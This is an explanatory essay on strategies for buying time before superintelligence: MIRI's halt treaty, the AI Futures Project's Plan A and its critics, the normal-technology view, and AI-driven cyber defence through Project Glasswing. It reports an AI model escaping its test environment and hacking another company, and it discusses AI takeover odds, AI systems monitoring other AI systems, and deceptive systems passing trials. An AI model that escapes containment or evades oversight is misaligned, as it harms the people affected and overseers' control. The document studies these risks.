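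Alignment research and work that buys time also draw on partly different resources. They compete for chips, and a company with few to spare has to choose between them. But a program's maintainers can check repairs to it, and diplomats can judge a draft agreement, without taking alignment researchers away from their work. Governments and charities can also pay for AI labour that a developer would never have spent on safety. For a company with only a few months' lead, it seems right to put alignment research first until its researchers can no longer keep up with the results. After that, additional AI labour is probably worth more if it can buy them time.

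## The case for stopping by agreement first

A lead of a few months may be enough for a company to get useful safety research out of its AI systems. But if making superintelligence safe takes decades, that lead won't help much, even if AI labour extends it by another month or two. Some researchers therefore want governments to agree to limit AI development to allow more time.

Two groups have worked this out in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, would stop development of more capable AI before it can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project would slow development and use very capable AI in the meantime.

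### MIRI's off switch and halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes that countries build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development whenever they decide to. They could then use it to begin a "halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI lasting until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely. The team thinks even governments sceptical about the risk from misaligned AI should want the off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

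The team compares a halt with three other futures. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium if rival countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and high if the US government races for dominance or if governments leave AI mostly to companies. The team still sees a medium risk that a halt would lead to something like a lasting authoritarian regime. It also concedes that a halt is not a complete strategy, because somebody would have to work out how to make AI safe during the halt.

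*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The treaty's main limit is on training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and require neither for smaller ones.

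These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the banned amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute every year. Because algorithms keep improving, the treaty would also prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence and research that would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their superintelligence projects if it had to.

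The coalition has to be nearly global because a smaller one wouldn't buy much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They admit that their treaty would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, and would risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist.

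### Why MIRI does not count on AI to win the time

Cotra expects the most useful protective labour to arrive when AI automates AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then, because they think automating AI research could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years, and nobody knows how to align such a system. On their view, there may be very little time to use that labour safely.

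MIRI's team also doubts that defenders would win if both sides had better tools. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives biological weapons as an example of a technology that looks much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Waiting for AI to help with verification also risks making a halt harder to verify. A halt is feasible to check today because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread or that training will need fewer of them.

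Some protective work could continue during a halt, because the treaty would let people keep using existing models. These could still find software flaws or help draft inspection rules. How much they could do would depend on when the halt began, since the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those available when the draft appeared.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made a more general argument against relying on AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. It has four premises:

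1. Soon after one developer can build AI capable of destroying humanity, others will be able to as well, and one of them will do it unless something stops them all.
2. Stopping them all takes a single decisive act. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act", and his usual example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.
3. People cannot carry out such an act without AI.
4. Any AI powerful enough to carry it out is also powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned.

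Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe without being aligned is too weak to stop others from building dangerous AI. He says nobody has managed to name a "pivotal weak act" because there isn't one.

People who favour protective work mostly reject premise 2. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, published the same month, arguing that aligned AI could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up opportunities that a misaligned system would otherwise use to grow. None of these has to be decisive on its own, and the same is true of the measures in Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's plans. For instance, better security could preserve a developer's lead while evidence from monitoring persuaded two governments to accept inspections. Governments would do the stopping, and AI would only have to make their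 agreement easier to reach or to check.

This is a good answer to the demand for a single act, but it leaves open whether the modest measures would add up to enough time. Several measures that each provide a few months could be enough if alignment needs two more years, but not if it needs thirty, unless they lead to a lasting agreement. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is therefore about how hard alignment is.

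MIRI's governance researchers reject premise 3. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, without help from more advanced AI. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. The treaty's limits on chips and research are meant to meet that condition.

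Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because the danger from an AI system depends on what people let it do as well as how capable it is. A system that designs an inspection device doesn't need control of anything, and engineers can test the design. But a recent incident gives Yudkowsky some support. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as discussed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. OpenAI failed to contain this model even though it was nowhere near able to stop the rest of the world from building dangerous AI.

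### The steps of Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It tells a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the main steps. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training, while existing models keep running. Within a year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Most other countries then join them in a body called the Consortium.

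Research restarts in 2030, but developers have to publish their training methods, which lets outsiders spot dangerous practices and other companies catch up. AI can improve only up to a limit, which both governments raise together until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field.

Plan A would use a treaty to lengthen the safe window, and AI would do most of its protective work during this pause. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the systems would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. The first job would be to make the systems trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. After that, billions of copies could work on the problem for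 several years.

Alexander gives several reasons for not taking longer. Arms-control agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, lasted barely two years. A secret project using hidden chips might catch up after a decade or so. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system that no inspector would find.

### Why not simply stop?

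The scenario includes a full shutdown as "Plan S", which is close to what MIRI wants. In an online discussion, an author from the AI Futures Project said it "might even be better than Plan A". But according to Hamamoto, the group expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. Alignment researchers would have made less progress by then, because they would have had only the old models to study and help them.

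MIRI could reply that Plan A may collapse too, and that this would leave the world with far more capable AI than if an agreement to stop collapsed. The choice depends largely on how long an agreement would last and whether AI at the level of the best human experts would help with alignment or try to undermine it. Someone who is more confident that the treaty would last than that the AI would help should prefer to stop.

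### Making progress reversible

During a ten-year slowdown, companies would keep building data centres. If the deal then broke down, everyone could race with much more computing power than before. Plan A tries to prevent this by making the new data centres easy to destroy.

The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips would need regular permission from the rival country to keep running. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy or disable the new centres, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had at the start. This arrangement is called "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan is also for AI to improve mainly through more computing power and less through better algorithms, because governments can destroy a data centre but can't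 take back a published idea.

### The odds

80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. This is slightly higher than the range they give in a supplement to the scenario. The supplement also contains estimates by one of the authors, Eli Lifland, of how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto gives these figures:

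| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
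| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Still, they give Plan C a much better chance of avoiding a takeover than Plan D, even though Plan C lasts only about a month longer. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the time more carefully.

These figures also bear on Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D. Replacing Plan D with Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points, compared with 15 for Plan C. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely is therefore worth about three times as much as doing the same for Plan C. Greenblatt's advice makes sense if making Plan A more likely is more than three times as hard.

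Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told 80,000 Hours that even a successful Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### If the deal breaks down

The most serious criticism of Plan A is that it could make a failed deal worse than no deal. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that all the new computing power could fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves.

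Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates that computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the plan. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take two weeks in 2033 or less than a day in 2040, leaving people no time to correct anything.

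How much this matters depends on how bad the alternative is. Davidson points out that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

To deal with this problem, the proposal calls for data centres that are easy to destroy. Davidson doubts that governments would destroy them. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after catching the United States cheating, since it would lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. By that stage, this would mean wrecking most of both countries' physical economies, and hesitating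 for even a few days could be fatal.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but it would give AI extraordinary power during a period whose purpose is to find out whether AI can be trusted.

Davidson's other, more attractive suggestion is that governments could stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. Software advances leak more easily to secret projects, and they may produce systems whose reasoning is harder for people to read. But governments could allow more chips later, whereas existing data centres would be very hard to get rid of. Davidson leans towards this version, though he still supports the basic idea of a slowdown.

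### Rules, motives and state power

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives each country the power to cripple the other's economy without saying how they would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way to make AI that keeps learning on the job, and American regulators think it is too dangerous. The president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. An AI Futures Project author replied that the group had debated how many rules to specify and would welcome better ones. Even without better rules, the author argued, openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on today's situation. That may be true once a deal is in place, but it doesn't show that either country would sign one.

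China may also see no need for a deal. In the scenario, it agrees because it is losing the race. The essay puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in robots, batteries, electricity and much else. The author conceded that China would have much less reason to join if it caught up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

Other critics fear what governments would do with the inspection equipment. The essay warns that governments could read almost everything people ask an AI, in a world where people use AI for nearly everything. Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, calls the plan central planning and says it would give states the tools for repression. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that there would be no central planner, that more companies and countries would have advanced AI, and that the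 American government can already look inside data centres if it wants to. The last point is weak, because a power that a government could use is less dangerous than equipment already installed and running. The reply to the essay gives a better answer, which is that Plan A would still work if far more AI use were exempt from record-keeping.

In the scenario, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario could include such a year. The authors say they are confident only that AI will transform the economy. Slower growth would leave less money for the payments meant to support people who lose their jobs, but also less dry tinder.

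Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside their own interests. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis, and that he hoped others would make it more persuasive. 80,000 Hours reports that he has since changed his mind and would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. If he is right, MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months may be too low.

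## The case for wide access and gradual adaptation

Cotra, Greenblatt and MIRI disagree about how to gain time, but they all expect AI to advance so fast that people will need more time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't expect this. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means. They still expect its capabilities to keep rising and most jobs to change almost beyond recognition.

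On this view, nobody needs to buy extra time, because the ordinary pace of change already leaves enough time to adapt. Holding back powerful models could even make things worse by keeping them from the people who defend hospitals, power grids and software.

### Capability and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that run at different speeds. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and use spreads through society. This last stage, diffusion, may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. A model's capability can improve suddenly, but most of its effects come only with the slower stages.

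Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity statistics showed little benefit. Factories gained much only after their owners had learned, through a lot of trial and error, to rearrange them around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Organisations are even slower to adopt AI where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied on information that comes too late to be useful.

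Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it. They expect organisations to withhold important decisions from a system until it has proved itself on lesser ones, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail long before it could do much damage. A deceptive system might pass these trials and misbehave later, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

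But slow diffusion gives people little protection from a system that can do damage from within the company that built it. OpenAI was still testing the model that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and no customer had to adopt it first. The automation of AI research would also happen inside AI companies, which have strong reasons to adopt their own tools quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject probability estimates like the ones Greenblatt and Lifland use to compare plans. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from a long record of past ones, but nobody has such a record for AI takeovers, or a precise model of how one would happen, so they treat these figures as personal guesses. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true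 risk is zero.

### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, instead of restricting who can build or use AI. Resilience overlaps heavily with what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation.

One of their reasons is that developers can't reliably build a model that refuses harmful requests, because the harm often depends on things outside the request. A marketing department and a criminal running a phishing scam might make the same request for a persuasive email. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, using email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and trained staff. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to defend against biological weapons.

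They also appeal to history. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares today's models with fuzzers, programs that find software flaws by trying huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have long searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited more from them than attackers did, because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. The American government did, however, try to restrict encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

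The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect because somebody still has to work out how to exploit the flaws a fuzzer finds, whereas AI may take over more of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about how far restrictions would have to go. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because weapons need enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan say AI has no such physical bottleneck, and that rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep a dangerous capability scarce, governments would have to restrict openly released models and perhaps license AI companies, then tighten the rules with each advance. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had neglected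 its defences would suffer more. MIRI's researchers would answer that specialised chips are such a bottleneck for now. That is a reason to control the next capability, but controlling chips does little about models that already exist.

Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some limits. They think testing models before release could give defenders useful extra time, and restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They would use any months gained to build resilience, which is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

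### The dispute over access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. The company said the model was too dangerous to release publicly. Instead, it gave access to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Giving a capable model to selected users before, or instead of, general release is called managed access.

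The case for giving a model to a small group first is that AI has become better at finding software flaws than at fixing them. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers may exploit the flaws faster than programmers can repair them. A head start lets the makers of widely used software repair it first, which also protects many people who don't use the model.

OpenAI set out a different approach that month in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026), the company opposed limiting such models to a few approved partners, and one of its policy officials pointed out that hostile groups can do real harm with less advanced models. OpenAI wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt.

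It proposed to do this through Trusted Access for Cyber, a tiered programme that gives people who pass checks more capable models that refuse fewer security requests. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* lists federal, state and local governments among the intended users, along with smaller infrastructure operators. OpenAI planned to reach those operators through security vendors and industry bodies. The plan also rejected unrestricted release. The two companies therefore agreed on checking who users were, but disagreed about how many defenders to admit and how quickly. Each extra user increases the risk that an attacker will get hold of an account, but defenders without access are easier to attack.

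Managed access has drawbacks even if it works. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who support it, describe three in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026). The first is delay, since a model withheld for security reasons might also have helped with lifesaving inventions.

Another argument for wide access is that outsiders can't check a developer's claims about a restricted model. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* notes that Anthropic published 245 pages on Mythos, but that the dangers it described were found in the company's own controlled experiments. The public has to trust the developer about how dangerous the model is, even though that danger is the main justification for restricting it.

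The third drawback is a gap between those with access and those without. Ee and Kraprayoon say that the first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, although important parts of the world's digital infrastructure lie elsewhere. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, criticises the same imbalance and urges India to update or replace its old systems.

Events in June 2026 also gave some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that restrictions grow. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5, another of its models, switched users to a weaker model without telling them if a request looked like an attempt to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The next day, Amazon told senior White House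 officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to comply with and withdrew both models for everyone, including Americans.

### Fast models and slow firms

Events since April 2025 support Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about the economy better than their claims about safety. AI capability has advanced quickly, as METR found at Anthropic, but the wider economy had shown little sign of a similar jump by the spring. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson considered whether AI is a normal technology. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed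 vulnerable.

Counting users can make AI adoption look much faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But a computer cost far more to try, and most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they can't show how quickly firms took up the models of 2026. The employment figures are newer, but they measure adoption only indirectly, since a firm could use AI heavily for some time before changing how many people it hired.

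In July 2026, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades, because so many things have to go right before an organisation gets much out of it (Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*).

Thompson was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal has no regulator to satisfy and loses little if the tool often fails. Slow adoption by firms is no evidence that attackers will be slow, so the case for wide access must depend on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

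*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if the technology isn't normal. Its author still thinks the policy conclusions of the normal-technology view may be right, because slowing down defenders while attackers speed up would be especially dangerous.

### Slow adoption also delays defence

The obstacles that keep AI from transforming a hospital's work also keep it from improving the hospital's security. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a hospital or utility needs people who can supervise a new tool and install it without disrupting services. Even a simple repair needs testing, because a faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as one from CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024.

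Ee and Kraprayoon are most concerned about organisations such as hospitals, water utilities and port authorities, which run critical services on old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. These organisations have been protected partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper, so this protection could disappear quickly. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied group of customers.

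Slow diffusion can also be a reason to buy time. Factories took decades to make good use of electricity, and a water utility may take years to make good use of an AI that repairs software, while attackers could have the same AI within months. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this danger and want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grid operators use AI to test their own defences. They also admit that the American government is bad at the coordination this requires.

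Ee and Kraprayoon propose a programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Governments would decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install them. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, already runs a small version of this. It is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and repairs flaws in hospital systems, and one team is building a digital replica of a whole hospital to test the software on. Whether access to a model is wide or narrow, most of the work that follows takes money, staff and time. Building resilience is therefore a good use of the months that managed access provides, but it does not remove the need for them.

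### Evidence that would count

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They would not count persuading someone to give money to charity, because people often do that willingly. Others can check these predictions. If AI clearly and repeatedly beat good teams of human forecasters, this would weaken their claim that people with ordinary tools can keep up.

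Narayanan and Kapoor also call the rate of adoption a key metric. Their view would be hard to defend if hospitals, courts and banks began handing consequential decisions to AI within a year or two of AI becoming able to make them. It would gain support if working hours spent with AI rose only slowly while the models improved rapidly.

An abrupt acceleration in AI research would be more damaging to the framework. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. The 2025 essay predicted that automation would play a gradually larger part in AI development, and METR's findings at Anthropic are compatible with this so far, since people remained in control. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their August 2026 essay, which gives early evidence that AI agents can't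 yet do open-ended AI research, but the evidence comes from only two case studies.

The best test of whether ordinary adaptation can handle misuse will come when openly released models can do what Mythos could do in April 2026. If losses from cyberattacks then stay roughly level, even at hospitals and schools, adaptation will have been enough. If losses rise sharply, but mainly among organisations that had not yet managed to use the new tools, that would strengthen the case for buying time and using it to help them. If well-equipped defenders also fell behind, AI would be helping attackers more than defenders, and the case for wide access would lose its main support.

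## Whether AI cyber defence puts defenders ahead

AI is probably already better at repairing software than at any other protective task, and developers have published more figures on this task than on the others. But AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them, and attackers' models may soon be able to find the same flaws.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's makers meant to prevent, such as reading private files. After someone discovers it, security staff triage it, which means confirming that it is real and judging how urgent it is. A programmer then writes a fix, called a patch, and tests that it doesn't break anything. Once the software's makers release the patch, an attacker can still exploit the vulnerability on each user's machine until that user installs it.

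DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested the early stages in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11. Patches counted without the software's volunteer maintainers having to accept them or users such as hospitals having to install them.

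### Finding flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has been trying the whole process on real software since April 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

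AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than any other stage. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Mythos found another flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic says that the model found nearly all the flaws from its first weeks of work without human guidance.

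The partners reported similar gains. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

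SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations to the project in June, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the count comes from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. The organisations that replied may also have found more flaws than those that did not.

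In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without seeing the details. If he is right about the other models, defenders outside Glasswing could have done much of this work themselves, but so could attackers, and the head start would be smaller than it looks.

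### Checking the reports

Triage is slower because people do most of it. For each suspected flaw in open-source software, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, judges its severity again and looks for an existing fix. They then write a report for the program's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, who are often volunteers. Anthropic gave these figures for its open-source scans in the May update:

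| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers had asked to see everything, so the reported flaws include some that nobody had assessed first. The model was right that a flaw existed about nine times out of ten, but it overestimated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws, which matters when maintainers have to decide what to fix first.

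Anthropic's model found suspected software flaws faster than the company could review them. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In response, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who sign up. These maintainers don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but they have to review the reports themselves.

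Whether that is a good trade depends on the quality of the reports. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner and judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, called AI reports from 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He especially liked reports that came with a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack, because an engineer can run it and see at once that the flaw is real.

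Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. He said in November that 19 of the 34 reports he had analysed were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Six were real but minor, and the other nine were still undecided.

Both results may be accurate. The testers looked only at findings the scanner had rated high or critical, across 48 projects, while Stenberg's figures cover one project. Maintainers also know what their software is supposed to guard against. An outsider might report that a user can crash a program when only someone who already controls the machine could do so. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic itself warns that the scanner can get a project's security assumptions wrong. Maintainers can correct this by specifying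 which inputs the scanner should treat as untrusted, but that also takes time.

Anthropic intends the scanner for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, since more reports would only add to the backlog at projects that can't keep up. But it means the scanner helps least where there are the fewest people to fix flaws.

### Writing and testing the fix

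Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer, because this figure can only include finished patches. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

AI can draft a patch quickly, as DARPA's contest showed, but deciding whether to accept the patch is harder. It may close one route to the flaw and leave another open, or change something that other software relies on. Somebody has to check for these problems, and that work grows as AI produces more patches.

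Companies working on their own code avoid some of the delay because they don't have to report each flaw to an outside project and wait for a volunteer to deal with it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used one of its less capable models to patch over 2,100 flaws. Mozilla could also have its own staff work on Firefox.

The later figures are less encouraging. By early October, organisations had released just over 9,300 patches for the roughly 135,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7%, although one patch can fix several flaws and the survey may have missed some patches. Most of the flaws were in the partners' own systems, so owning the code is evidently not enough to get flaws patched quickly.

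Open-source projects seem to be doing worse still. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, counts 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's public records as of 2 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Over the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure".

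Dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings makes the fix rate look too low, because Anthropic hadn't yet checked or reported most of the findings. Its ledger lists 7,349 of them individually, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn findings, and maintainers had fixed about 4% of those 5,276. The ledger probably omits some fixes too. VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic's work, more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

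Even so, the gap is large. In May, Anthropic attributed the small number of patches partly to having sent most of the reports only recently. That explanation was much weaker by November, at least for the reports it sent in spring.

### Release and installation

Releasing a patch can help attackers before it helps everyone else. They can compare the new code with the old to work out the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. AI makes this quicker too.

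Security researchers usually allow for the delay by keeping a flaw's details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. In November Anthropic shortened its 90-day window to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Waiting looks more dangerous if someone else's AI could find the same flaw in the meantime. But a short deadline can make the details public before an overworked maintainer has fixed the flaw, and it doesn't make hospitals install updates faster.

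Large software companies are releasing more patches. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual, and Anthropic says the number from Microsoft is also growing. Organisations that use the software still have to test each patch against their own systems and find a time to restart those systems without too much disruption.

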